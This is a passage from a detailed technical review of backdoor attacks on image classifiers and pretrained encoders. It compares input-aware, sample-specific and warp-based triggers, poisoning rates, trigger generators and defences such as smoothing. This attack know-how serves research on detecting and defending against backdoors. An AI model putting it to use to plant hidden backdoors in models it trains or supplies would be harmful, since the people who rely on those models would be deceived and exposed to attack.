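Trigger inversion succeeds if it finds any one trigger of this kind, so a thousand different ones give it a thousand possible solutions. This fits the index of 9.43, although Nguyen and Tran's experiment does not show which common feature the classifier had learned.

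Backdoored classifiers tend to respond to varied triggers even without being trained on them. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) concludes that a model generalises from the trigger used in training, so that a whole distribution of related triggers sets off the backdoor. In *Lilith*, the attacker poisons the training data with one trigger, then attacks the deployed model with a family of other triggers that were not in the training data. Their success rates were high, only slightly below that of the original trigger. Success depended on whether a new trigger produced internal activations close to those of the training trigger, so two triggers can look quite different to a person but have nearly the same effect on the classifier.

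Measuring diversity inside the classifier instead of in pixels does not make triggers non-reusable either. *NAG* and *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* use diversity terms that push apart the activations that different perturbations cause in the network under attack. But *NAG*'s generator makes its perturbations from random numbers, without taking any image as input, and is trained to make each one fool the classifier on whatever image it is added to. The perturbations are therefore reusable even though they cause different activations. To tie a trigger to one image, training has to penalize it for working on others.

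How much non-reusability appears without such a penalty depends on the data. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) uses a network that hides the same short text in every image as faint noise. The noise differs from image to image, and the paper's definition of "sample-specific" demands no more than that. The attacker only poisons the dataset, and the victim trains the classifier in the usual way, without any cross-trigger examples. The experimenters then gave each test image the noise made for another:

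| Dataset | Success with own trigger | Success with borrowed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (200 classes of objects) | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M (faces of 100 people) | 100% | 98.1% |

On the faces, every image had a different trigger, but a trigger made for one image almost always worked on another. The paper suggests that this is because faces resemble each other, so a trigger learned on one carries over to the next. On the more varied ImageNet pictures, most triggers failed on images they weren't made for, although the training did not require this. Visually diverse triggers can therefore be partly non-reusable, but an attacker cannot count on this and has to test for it. Testing each trigger only on its own image would have made the two backdoors look equally specific.

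Non-reusability is also a matter of degree. *BELT* (2023) rates a backdoor's exclusivity from 0 to 1 by how much the trigger can be disturbed before it stops working. Near 0, almost any disturbed version still sets off the backdoor, while near 1 only the exact original does. High exclusivity makes a backdoor harder to find, but it also means that slight damage to the trigger disables it. The measure concerns disturbed copies of one trigger, whereas cross-trigger accuracy concerns triggers made for other images, but the same trade-off applies. An attacker wants the classifier to reject the truck's trigger on a frog and still accept the frog's own trigger after some loss of image quality. Random partners work fairly well for this because they mostly train the classifier to reject triggers that are far from the right one.

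### The run in which everything failed

In the remaining cell of the table, with cross-trigger mode but no diversity loss, clean accuracy, attack success rate and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at about 10%. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to contradictory labels. If the generator gives every image the same trigger, a frog image with its own trigger is identical to the same image with a truck's trigger, so the same picture is labeled "airplane" in attack mode and "frog" in cross-trigger mode.

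The contradiction does rule out success on both tests at once. When the triggers are identical, both tests use the same pictures, and an answer can be right on both only if the image really shows an airplane. The attack success rate and the cross-trigger accuracy can therefore add up to at most 110%. In the full attack they add up to about 187%, which no universal trigger could achieve. But the limit would allow 55% on each test, or 100% on one and 10% on the other. The failed run reached about 20% in total, far below that limit.

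The chance-level accuracy on clean images is even more puzzling, because no clean image has a contradictory label. About 80 images in each batch of 100 carry no trigger and have correct labels. A classifier could learn these normally and hedge between two answers whenever it detects the trigger, which would give the loss of about 13.9 mentioned above. Even a classifier that ignored triggers would have a loss of about 46 if it always answered confidently, and only about 33 if it gave the true class a probability of 90% and "airplane" 10%. By comparison, a classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per image, or 230 for the batch. Chance-level accuracy therefore means that training failed to find far better solutions, not that the classifier compromised between conflicting labels. One of those solutions, ignoring triggers, is no harder to learn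 than ordinary image classification.

Other experiments confirm that networks can cope with much worse labels than those in the failed run, where only about one in ten was wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added ten randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image to the training set, and a large network still classified about 85% of clean test images correctly. They also found that wrong labels do less damage on images unlike the real data, and that mislabelled images of pure noise did not reduce accuracy. Networks tolerated systematic errors as long as the correct label stayed the most frequent by a small margin. Clean frogs are always labelled "frog", but triggered frogs are labelled "frog" and "airplane" equally often, which removes that margin, so accuracy on triggered frogs would suffer.

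Nguyen and Tran's later experiments with warped images also suggest this. In some, the warps were so weak that the triggered images looked almost like clean ones, so one training image in ten was in effect mislabeled. They report that the network treated these images as label noise, and that the attack success rate dropped while clean accuracy remained stable.

The comparison with label noise is limited because Rolnick and colleagues trained on fixed pictures, while the generator in the input-aware attack keeps changing the triggered ones. They also tried four learning rates for each noise level and kept the best, and noisier labels generally did best with lower rates. Unstable joint training at a starting rate of 0.01 could therefore plausibly have caused the failure, as could a numerical fault. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10% on clean images, but its attack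 success rate with a single target label would be 0% or 100%. Scores of 10% on all three tests therefore suggest that the answers were unrelated to the picture, or that the attack was all-to-all.

As a control to separate these explanations, an experimenter could stamp one fixed patch on a fifth of the training images, label half of those "airplane" and the other half correctly, and train a classifier without a generator. The labels would be as contradictory as in the failed run. If clean accuracy were still near 94%, as the results on label noise suggest, the collapse would have to come from how the two networks train together.

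## How well does the attack work, and what does it cost the attacker?

On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran's full attack reaches a clean accuracy of 94.65%, an attack success rate of 99.32% and a cross-trigger accuracy of 88.16%. The first two figures were the same without cross-trigger mode, so tying each trigger to one image didn't reduce clean accuracy or attack success on this dataset. The main drawback for the attacker is the access needed at the moment of attack.

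### How often a borrowed trigger still works

Ma and colleagues reran the published code with a single target label and both trigger probabilities set to 0.1. They added two harder datasets, VGGFace with photographs of 100 people and a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. These images are 224 × 224 pixels, so each has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy | Shortfall |
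|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 99.4% | 88.6% | 5.3 points |
| GTSRB | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 3.1 points |
| VGGFace | 90.1% | 89.8% | 98.5% | 82.5% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet subset | 83.8% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 2.2 points |

The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which a customer could hardly notice. The last column shows the shortfall, which is the backdoored model's clean accuracy minus its cross-trigger accuracy. The ImageNet subset has the lowest cross-trigger accuracy but also the smallest shortfall, because the classifier gets many of the subset's pictures wrong even without a trigger.

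Cross-trigger accuracy can fall short for two reasons. The trigger borrowed from another image may still activate the backdoor, so the image gets the target label. Or the trigger may hide details needed to classify the image correctly, so it gets some other wrong label. Both count as errors, but the difference matters to a defender who has captured a trigger and pastes it onto clean images, because only the first kind of error would make those images switch to the same label.

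Some of the shortfall could come from pairs of pictures in the same class. The earlier estimate, that a classifier could reach 91% on CIFAR-10 by matching triggers only to an image's class, assumed that it classifies every clean picture correctly. With a clean accuracy of 94.65%, it would be right on about 86 of every 100 pairs: 85 of the 90 mixed pairs and one of the ten same-class pairs. Nguyen and Tran measured 88.16%, and Ma and colleagues 88.6%. The classifier therefore probably also rejects some triggers borrowed from pictures of the same class, even on CIFAR-10.

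On VGGFace, only about 1 in 100 random pairs of pictures show the same person, so class-only triggers would explain about one point of the shortfall. The resemblance between faces may explain the other six, as it may in the earlier experiment with invisible noise. Similar faces may receive similar triggers, and the classifier may then accept some triggers made for other faces. Cross-trigger training keeps this effect small. Even if every error were a false "target" answer, a trigger made for another face would work on no more than 17.5% of the faces.

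An attacker can reduce the shortfall by changing the training mix. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran varied the probabilities of using attack images and borrowed triggers one at a time, keeping the other at 0.1. Training on more borrowed triggers raised cross-trigger accuracy from 80% to 93%, well above what class-only matching allows. Training on more attack images brought the attack success rate close to 100% and, to their surprise, also raised cross-trigger accuracy.

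The earlier example of a 100-image batch suggests a reason for this surprising result. With 10 cross-trigger images in the batch, a classifier that detects triggers but cannot match them to images has a loss of at least 13.9 if there are 10 attack images, and at least 22.5 if there are 30. The classifier therefore gains more from learning to match triggers to images when there are more attack images, and this helps it on both kinds of image.

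### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, trained input-aware backdoors so that they could test repair methods on them. They did the same with a BadNets patch and with WaNet, the fixed warp. Besides CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Dataset | BadNets patch | Input-aware attack | WaNet |
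|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.96% / 94.51% | 90.71% / 95.06% | 91.65% / 99.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.39% / 88.93% | 63.57% / 86.25% | 69.72% / 99.40% |
| GTSRB | 97.51% / 94.81% | 96.55% / 92.35% | 97.22% / 99.71% |

The input-aware attack succeeds about as often as the patch, and the warp succeeds more often than either. The input-aware attack's success rates are clearly lower than in the 2020 paper. Training time may be one reason, since Song and colleagues trained the generator and classifier together for at most 75 epochs instead of about 600. But the patch also reached only 94.51% on CIFAR-10, so their general set-up may be another reason. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

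On CIFAR-100, the backdoor seems to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. When Song and colleagues pruned part of the input-aware model and trained it briefly on clean images, its clean accuracy rose by 5.17 points. The same treatment lowered the patched model's accuracy by 0.55 points. Either the input-aware backdoor or the shortened training behind it had apparently reduced the classifier's accuracy. Song and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success rate for these models, so the results confirm that the triggers work but not that they are non-reusable.

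*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* reports tests on unbalanced datasets, in which some classes have far more training images than others. On an unbalanced CIFAR-10, the input-aware attack succeeded about 93% of the time on average. Its success rate was 96% against a vision transformer, whose design is quite different from the networks in the original tests, and 97% on an unbalanced ten-class subset of ImageNet.

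Logit adjustment, a common correction for unbalanced data, weakened the attack. It shifts the classifier's scores in favour of rare classes to make up for their few training images. With this correction, the attack success rate was 97.50% when the target label was a rare class but only 74.83% when it was a common one. For images from rare classes with a common target, it fell to 64.06%. This drop makes sense because the correction favours the image's rare true class over the common target. An attacker who knows about the correction can choose a rare target.

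In all these tests, researchers planted the backdoor in models they had trained for the purpose. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) comes closer to practice by planting backdoors in models taken from phone apps. But it uses a different attack, with triggers that people can hardly see, so it does not show that the input-aware method would work on those models.

### Smoothing and colour reduction

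A defender could try to damage the trigger before the image reaches the classifier. Nguyen and Tran tested two ways to do this that need little computation. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbourhood, which removes fine detail. Colour reduction rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels.

Rounding pixel values erases a faint trigger at most pixels in a picture but exaggerates it at a few. For example, eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 are about 0.143 apart. A white pattern with a mask value of 0.032 changes a pixel of 0.15 to 0.177, and both values round to 0.143, so the change disappears. The same pattern changes a pixel of 0.20 to 0.226, but these values round to 0.143 and 0.286, which makes the change more than five times as large.

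In the single-target attack, processing the images greatly reduced clean accuracy, but triggered images still received the target label. In the all-to-all attack, clean accuracy and attack success rate fell together. The two attack rules would produce this contrast even if their triggers survived processing equally well, so it doesn't show that single-target triggers are tougher. Suppose smoothing lowers clean accuracy to 60% but doesn't affect the classifier's detection of triggers. A single-target attack still succeeds nearly every time, because the classifier can answer "airplane" without recognising what the picture shows. An all-to-all attack succeeds only about 60% of the time, because the classifier has to recognise a frog before it can give the label that follows "frog".

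The single-target result could also occur without working triggers. A classifier that has never seen heavily smoothed images may give most of them the same label. If that label happens to be the target, the attack success rate will be high even if smoothing has destroyed every trigger. Counting how many smoothed clean images receive the target label would show whether this is happening. The all-to-all attack avoids the problem because a classifier that gives most images the same label can't produce a high success rate on it.

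The practical result for the defender is much the same under both rules, since no strength of processing stopped the attack while leaving the classifier useful.

If the single-target triggers did survive smoothing, the classifier must accept a fairly wide range of triggers for each image, because a classifier that accepted only the exact trigger would reject a blurred one. This would fit the cross-trigger errors on CIFAR-10 and VGGFace.

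### What the attacker has to provide

Besides control over the whole training process, the original method needs about 600 epochs of training, which means processing some 30 million pictures on CIFAR-10. Later researchers used much less. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) trained each of its six attacks, including this one, for 100 epochs. This and the runs by Song and colleagues suggest that computing time is a modest obstacle for anyone who already trains models for others.

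Delivering the trigger is harder. The input-aware generator computes each trigger from the picture itself, which changes with the camera angle and the light, so a printed sticker will not work. The same trigger would probably work on a nearly identical video frame, because the generator and the classifier are continuous, but a car approaching a sign soon produces frames that differ considerably. The attacker must therefore alter the image between the camera and the classifier, or attack a system that accepts image files, such as a website that checks uploaded photographs. Once the attacker has the file, adding the trigger is quick, since it takes one pass through the two small generator networks and one application of the injection formula.

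Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that the triggers are visible and unnatural, but point out that a visible trigger can still fool an automated system that nobody is watching. However, *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) argues that visible triggers and the need to control training greatly reduce the threat in practice.

The problem can get worse with other data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, measured how much several attacks alter pictures. They did this partly with CLIP, a model trained on images and text that can rate qualities such as how noisy or natural a picture looks. Most triggered images scored close to the clean ones, but the input-aware attack could seriously damage pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes. Wu and colleagues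 attribute this to training that does not control how much the triggered picture differs from the clean one. The norm loss discourages large mask values but sets no hard limit.

Triggers can be made fainter, but the attack then succeeds less often. The attack proposed in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack* also trains a trigger generator with a diversity loss, and has a setting for the strength of the trigger. On unbalanced CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 97.26% at a strength of 0.1 to 82.28% at 0.05 and 19.18% at 0.01. Raising the weight of the diversity loss from 0.1 to 0.5 also reduced the success rate, from 97.59% to 89.02%. These results are for a different attack, but the input-aware generator has the same trade-off between its losses.

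### Would adversarial examples do the same job?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper doubted that an attacker needs this backdoor, since adversarial examples require no tampering with the training. The reviewer argued that the space of possible images is so large that the changes will differ from one image to the next without any diversity loss.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fools an untampered model, but in "a strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker has to modify the classifier. The traditional advantage of a backdoor is convenience. According to *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020), an adversarial attacker must calculate a new change for each sample, while a backdoor attacker uses one fixed trigger for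 all of them. The input-aware attack lacks this advantage because its triggers differ by input, and the attacker must still control the training.

Work on normally trained models strengthens the objection. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for "natural backdoors", meaning fixed transformations that consistently fool a model nobody has tampered with. They found 315 in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a fixed function computed a different pattern and position for each picture and made the model classify every cat picture they tested as a bird. The triggers covered 6% of the picture, the same as in the planted backdoor they used for comparison. This function comes close to a trigger generator for a clean model, but it worked from one class to one other class, and Tao and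 colleagues did not require a trigger to fail on other images.

Nguyen and Tran replied that an adversarial attacker has no control over the model, which may have been hardened against such attacks, whereas a backdoor attacker can train the model for a success rate near 100%. They added that their generator is much faster than the optimisation behind most adversarial examples, and that adversarial changes for different images sometimes converge on one universal pattern. The speed argument is the weakest, because an attacker can also train a generator to make adversarial changes in a single pass, as *NAG* and *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* do. The hardening argument is better, because Tao and colleagues removed the natural backdoors they studied by retraining, losing less than 2% in accuracy. A careful model owner can therefore prevent an attacker who did not train the model from using such backdoors.

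Ma and colleagues give a more technical reply, based on the very high scores that joint training produces for the target label. They add that detectors built for adversarial examples work poorly on such inputs because the model makes these errors with such high confidence and because training has changed the model's statistics.

Other backdoor research supports the point about confidence. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that it takes many more small adversarial steps to change the label of a triggered image than that of a clean one. Triggered images therefore lie deeper inside the region that the classifier assigns to their label. But the paper also notes that defenders have used this difference to recognise triggered images. Changed statistics can help defenders too, and Ma and colleagues built their own detector on them.

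High confidence is also not very distinctive, because an adversarial attacker can keep changing an image after the label flips to raise the classifier's confidence further. The attacker is usually limited by how much change a person would notice. Since the input-aware triggers are visible, a fair comparison would allow the adversarial attacker equally visible changes.

Both replies compare the wrong attackers: someone who trained the model and an outsider who must take it as it is. A supplier who trains a model honestly can keep a copy and use full knowledge of its weights to search for adversarial examples. This supplier has the same access as the backdoor attacker but leaves no backdoor for an inspector to find. Planting a backdoor is worthwhile only if it gives the supplier something this search does not, such as triggers that still work after smoothing or the customer's own hardening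 of the model.

A backdoor may also not stay under its maker's control. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied models with four kinds of backdoor, including the input-aware one. They measured how the original trigger shifts a model's internal activations, then searched for other image changes that cause the same shift. An ordinary adversarial search aimed at the target label, which used no knowledge of the trigger, had comparable success and could lead to the same region of activations. Someone without the generator may therefore be able to exploit the backdoor by computing a new trigger for each image, even though non-reusability prevents them from copying a trigger from one image to another.

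The replies show that a backdoored classifier treats its triggers differently from ordinary adversarial changes, but not that this difference justifies the extra access. After reading Nguyen and Tran's answer, the reviewer was still not convinced that the attack had realistic value, and thought that an attacker with so much control should achieve more than visible, resource-intensive triggers. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer, who weighed the reviews together, recommended the paper mainly for its novelty and called it "imperfect but interesting".

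A researcher could measure how much the attacker gains by controlling the classifier's training. They would train one classifier without the backdoor and another with it, then freeze the clean classifier's weights and train a trigger generator against it, using the same mask limit and diversity loss. TrojanVision already has a setting for this. They would then compare the two attacks on success rate, cross-trigger accuracy and survival after smoothing or hardening.

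## How do other attacks vary their triggers?

Most other attacks with changing triggers vary them using random numbers or the image itself, without a diversity loss or cross-trigger mode.

### Patches made from random numbers

Salem and colleagues use small square patches as triggers. In their simplest attack, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills each patch with new random pixel values and puts it at one of a few permitted positions. The classifier learns to give the target label whenever a patch like this appears in one of those positions. The attack succeeded on every triggered test image from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and stayed the same on the other two.

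Salem and colleagues' Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) is a small network that turns a list of random numbers into a patch. The attacker trains it together with the classifier. No loss term rewards differences between patches, and on MNIST they came out looking nearly the same, which is the collapse that the diversity loss is meant to prevent. Salem and colleagues attribute this partly to MNIST's simplicity, and their CIFAR-10 patches varied more. On MNIST, they solved the problem by adding an extra dropout layer at the end of the generator, which sets random parts of the finished patch to zero. The patches then looked clearly different, and the attack still succeeded every time.

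An attacker may want several target labels. With Random Backdoor or BaN, each label then needs its own trigger positions in the image, because the patterns carry no information about the label. The conditional version, c-BaN, also feeds the desired label into the generator, which makes a different kind of patch for each label, so all labels can share the same positions. With a backdoor for every CIFAR-10 class, a c-BaN model had 92% accuracy on clean images, compared with 92.4% for an ordinary model, and gave nearly all triggered images the label the attacker wanted.

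A trigger's position can't vary as freely as its pattern. c-BaN worked as well with 16 permitted positions as with four, but clean accuracy and attack success both dropped significantly when Salem and colleagues let the trigger appear anywhere.

None of these generators receives the image as input, so every patch has to work on every image. An attacker can therefore print a patch and stick it on an object. If a system rejects a triggered picture, the attacker can send the same picture again with a new patch, whereas the input-aware generator always gives a picture the same trigger. But a defender can also cut out a patch, paste it onto other images and see their labels change.

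Because the patches don't depend on the image, they also transfer easily between datasets. Salem and colleagues trained BaN and c-BaN on CIFAR-10, averaged the colour channels to make the patches grey, and used them to poison MNIST. The victim's classifier, trained normally, gave the target label on all triggered images. An attacker who already has a generator therefore needs access only to the training data, and must poison about 10% of it.

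### Hidden text, traced edges and a fixed warp

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (ISSBA) makes triggers that depend on the image. It uses steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. The attacker trains an encoder network to hide a short text in a picture while barely changing how it looks, together with a decoder network that reads the text back. The attacker then hides the same text in some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the target. Poisoning 2% of the training set was enough for a success rate above 95%.

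The triggers vary because the encoder adapts the noise to each picture to keep the change inconspicuous, but no loss compares the noise in one picture with that in another. The decoder must recover the same text from every picture, which suggests that the noise patterns share some signature a classifier can learn. That would explain why borrowed triggers worked so well on faces. The backdoor also responded to triggered pictures of pure random noise, and an encoder trained on faces was as effective for attacking an ImageNet classifier as one trained on ImageNet. But fewer than a quarter of borrowed triggers worked on ImageNet, so the signature must depend at least partly on the picture.

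*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes each trigger from a picture's edges instead of hidden text. The attack traces the edges in dark red, then passes the result through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore the original picture. The output looks clean to a person but keeps traces of the marking that a classifier can detect. Different pictures have different edges, so the triggers differ without any diversity loss. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, and the paper reports that a trigger made for one picture doesn't work on another. If so, a trigger made from edges may be more specific to its picture than one made from hidden text, perhaps because traces of one picture's edges rarely line up with the edges of another.

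WaNet varies its trigger even less than ISSBA. Nguyen and Tran choose random shifts for a 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolate them smoothly across the whole image, and bend every picture with the resulting warp, so the same warp works on every image. The pixels still change differently in each picture, because shifting a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing while shifting the outline of a frog changes many pixels. People asked to tell triggered pictures from clean ones were wrong on 28% of them, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

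WaNet's noise mode trains the classifier to reject wrong triggers. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled 93.55% of pictures with a disturbed warp, against 94.15% of clean ones. This test resembles cross-trigger accuracy, but WaNet's correct warp is the same for every picture, whereas in the input-aware attack a trigger that is right for one picture is wrong for the next.

### Learned noise

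Other attacks keep a generator that looks at the image but drop the diversity loss. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, train one to add faint noise:

T(x) = x + g(x), with no value in g(x) larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the noise invisible. As in the input-aware attack, the attacker controls the whole training process. The classifier learns from clean and triggered images, weighted equally, while the generator learns only to make the classifier assign the target label to triggered images. Training can get stuck if the two networks are updated in quick alternation, so Doan and colleagues train the classifier for a number of steps on triggers from a fixed generator before replacing that generator with an improved one. At the end, they train the classifier alone. They report success rates of 100% on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

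Doan and colleagues' training objective doesn't require triggers to vary between images, although they describe that variation as the primary advantage of this design. A generator that gave every image the same noise could satisfy both the attack loss and the size limit, and training wouldn't penalise a trigger for working on a second image.

The noise may also be too faint for some uses. Doan and colleagues give its size as 1/1000 to 1/200 of the input. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so saving a triggered picture would erase any change smaller than about 0.002. An attacker who has to submit ordinary files could use only the upper part of their range.

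*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) gives the generator the target label as well as the image, so the attacker can choose any class when attacking. An extra penalty keeps the triggers small and sparse.

In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) look for triggers that work even if the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Correct labels make the poisoning much harder to notice, because a person checking the data sees airplanes labelled "airplane". They also make the attack harder, because the classifier can learn from the picture and ignore the trigger. When the researchers added a BadNets patch to correctly labelled training images, the classifier gave the target label to only 5.49% of triggered test images.

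The attacker in COMBAT can't train the victim's classifier, so they train a substitute. They update the substitute and the generator in turns, then use the generator to add noise to some of the target-class images. When they altered half of CIFAR-10's airplane images, or 5% of the training set, the attack succeeded 97.73% of the time. When the victim's network design differed from the substitute's, the success rate was 87% to 99% on CIFAR-10, but it fell to 23% against a vision transformer on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

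The generator is trained with three losses. One rewards the target label, one keeps the noise small, and one requires a clean classifier to still label the triggered image correctly. Huynh and colleagues added the third because without it the generator produced universal adversarial noise, which fools even a classifier that hasn't been backdoored. In one test, a victim trained only on clean data gave the target label to 91.29% of triggered images when the generator was trained without this loss, and to 6.60% when it was trained with it. The generator produced noise that they describe as universal even though it received each image as input, so access to the image doesn't by itself make triggers image-specific.

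The same safeguard appears in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), which trains a generator for a backdoor that the attacker can later revoke. Its losses train the trigger to work after the backdoor is planted and to stop working after "unlearning", a procedure for removing the influence of chosen training data. Another loss requires a clean model to give the same prediction with and without the trigger. None of these losses compares the triggers of two images.

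### A diversity loss without a planted backdoor

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the input-aware generator, with a diversity weight of 1 and a cross-trigger probability of 0.1. It trains the generator against classifiers trained only on clean data, so its results help show how much an attacker gains by controlling the classifier's training. On CIFAR-10, the generator succeeds on 59.73% of images against ResNet18, a standard network design. The input-aware attack succeeds on more than 99% when the generator and classifier are trained together.

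The gap of about 40 points suggests that joint training matters a great deal for input-specific triggers. It mattered little for COMBAT's universal noise, which fooled a clean model 91.29% of the time and a poisoned one 94.72%. Requiring a different trigger for each image may make a clean model harder to exploit. The comparison is loose because the two studies also used different forms of trigger and trained their generators differently. Pang and colleagues mainly measured attack success and clean accuracy, so some of their triggers may work on more than one image.

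Pang and colleagues aimed to hide a weakness in a network's design instead of its weights. Neural architecture search is an automatic procedure for choosing a network's operations and connections. It takes a lot of computation, so a user might download a design someone else found and train it on their own data. Pang and colleagues searched 15,625 possible designs for one that a trigger generator could easily learn to fool.

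The researchers scored each candidate design using the neural tangent kernel, because testing it fully would have meant training a classifier and a generator. This kernel is a matrix that describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. They calculated it for the generator's weights, with an untrained classifier attached to the generator's output. The score is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a low ratio means that the generator should train easily. Across 900 random designs, those with low scores tended to have high attack success rates, while the score had little relation to clean accuracy. The search then repeatedly took a good design, swapped one operation for another, and scored the result.

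| Network design | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success after the victim retrains from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 81.51% | 64.57% |
| ResNet18 | 59.73% | 31.15% |
| Random design I | 53.21% | 39.72% |
| Random design II | 47.04% | 45.02% |

The last column matters most for an attacker who supplies only the design, because the victim's weights will differ from those the generator was trained on. The chosen design is clearly weaker than the others, but only by degree. On CIFAR-100, attack success after retraining was just five points higher for this design than for ResNet18. Among 32 close variants that differed only in the size of some filters, success ranged from 48% to 87%. Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations create shortcuts for recognising triggers, but they leave the causes to later work. "Backdoor" fits only loosely here, since the attacker picked a design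 that happens to be easy to fool and nobody trained a hidden response into the model.

### What the word "dynamic" hides

Papers often call all of these triggers "dynamic" or "sample-specific". The table compares them by what each trigger depends on and whether it can be reused.

| Attack | What the trigger depends on | Does it work on other images? | What makes triggers vary | What the attacker must control |
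|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware attack | The image | Seldom; training penalises it | Diversity loss | The whole training process |
| Random Backdoor | Random numbers | Yes | Random draws | Training data |
| BaN | Random numbers | Yes | Random input, plus dropout | The whole training process, or training data with a ready-made generator |
| c-BaN | Random numbers and the target label | Yes | Random input, plus dropout | As for BaN |
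| ISSBA | The image and a fixed text | 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, 98.1% on faces | The encoder adapts to the image | Training data |
| Edge tracing (Zhang and colleagues) | The image's edges | Reportedly not | Edges differ between images | Training data |
| WaNet | One fixed warp | Yes | Nothing; the warp is always the same | The whole training process |
| LIRA | The image | Training does not penalise it | The generator sees the image | The whole training process |
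| COMBAT | The image | Training does not penalise it | The generator sees the image | Training data, with labels unchanged |
| Architecture search | The image | Generator training penalises it | Diversity loss | The network's design |

Only the input-aware attack and the architecture search built on it have an explicit diversity term. In the other attacks, triggers vary because the inputs used to make them vary, and the triggers may differ only slightly if those inputs have little effect on the generator's output.

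The definition in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* doesn't separate these cases. It only requires different images to have different triggers, so the answer depends on what counts as the trigger. Suppose it is the change in the pixels. From the injection formula, the change is

B(x, t) − x = m·(p − x)

which depends on the image *x* even for a BadNets patch. A white square with a mask of 1 raises a pixel of 0.2 by 0.8 and a pixel of 0.7 by only 0.3. By this reading almost every backdoor is sample-specific. Suppose instead that the trigger is whatever the attacker holds fixed. Then WaNet has one warp and ISSBA has one hidden text, and neither is sample-specific.

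Putting one image's trigger on another image and checking the label it receives is more informative than comparing how the triggers look. BaN's patches look more varied than ISSBA's faint noise, but all of them still work on other images, while most of ISSBA's triggers do not on ImageNet. A defender who captures a single BaN patch can therefore use it in a cut-and-paste check, even if the other patches look very different.

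The loose terminology has confused even specialists. Zhang and colleagues list the input-aware attack, ISSBA and WaNet together as dynamic attacks. In their introduction they criticise the input-aware attack because its triggers are often not exclusive to one image, but in their review of earlier work they say this of ISSBA instead. The measurements support the criticism of ISSBA, at least on faces. Huynh and colleagues use the terms more carefully, calling COMBAT's ordinary triggers "input-dependent" and treating an input-aware version as a separate variant.

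### Pretrained encoders and phone apps

Attacks with image-dependent triggers also target pretrained encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features instead of assigning it a label. Other people then train small classifiers on those features for their own tasks. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) plants a backdoor in an encoder trained by self-supervised learning, which uses pictures without labels, so that classifiers built on the encoder inherit the backdoor.

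Some attacks hide the same text in each picture, much as ISSBA does, and fine-tune an encoder until triggered pictures have features similar to those of a reference picture from the target class. Other losses keep the features of clean pictures close to what they were before fine-tuning. These attacks have no diversity term, and their attack loss moves the features of all triggered pictures towards the same point.

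For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, they tested classifiers for three tasks. STL10 contains everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-10, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers:

| Task | Success with a clean encoder | Success with the backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 8.61% | 96.57% | 76.14% → 76.28% |
| GTSRB | 4.83% | 65.19% | 81.84% → 64.92% |
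| SVHN | 20.98% | 24.41% | 61.72% → 55.98% |

On SVHN the backdoor barely raised the success rate above the 20.98% that a clean encoder gives, which is high because the target class is so common there. On GTSRB clean accuracy fell by 17 points, which a user with another encoder to compare would probably notice. An older attack with a fixed white square succeeded more than 98% of the time on all three tasks. Part of the difference may come from the hidden text, since Wang and colleagues used a weaker version of it for GTSRB and SVHN. Their attack worked well only when the new task resembled the pretraining data, and the same was true with a second encoder, pretrained on STL10.

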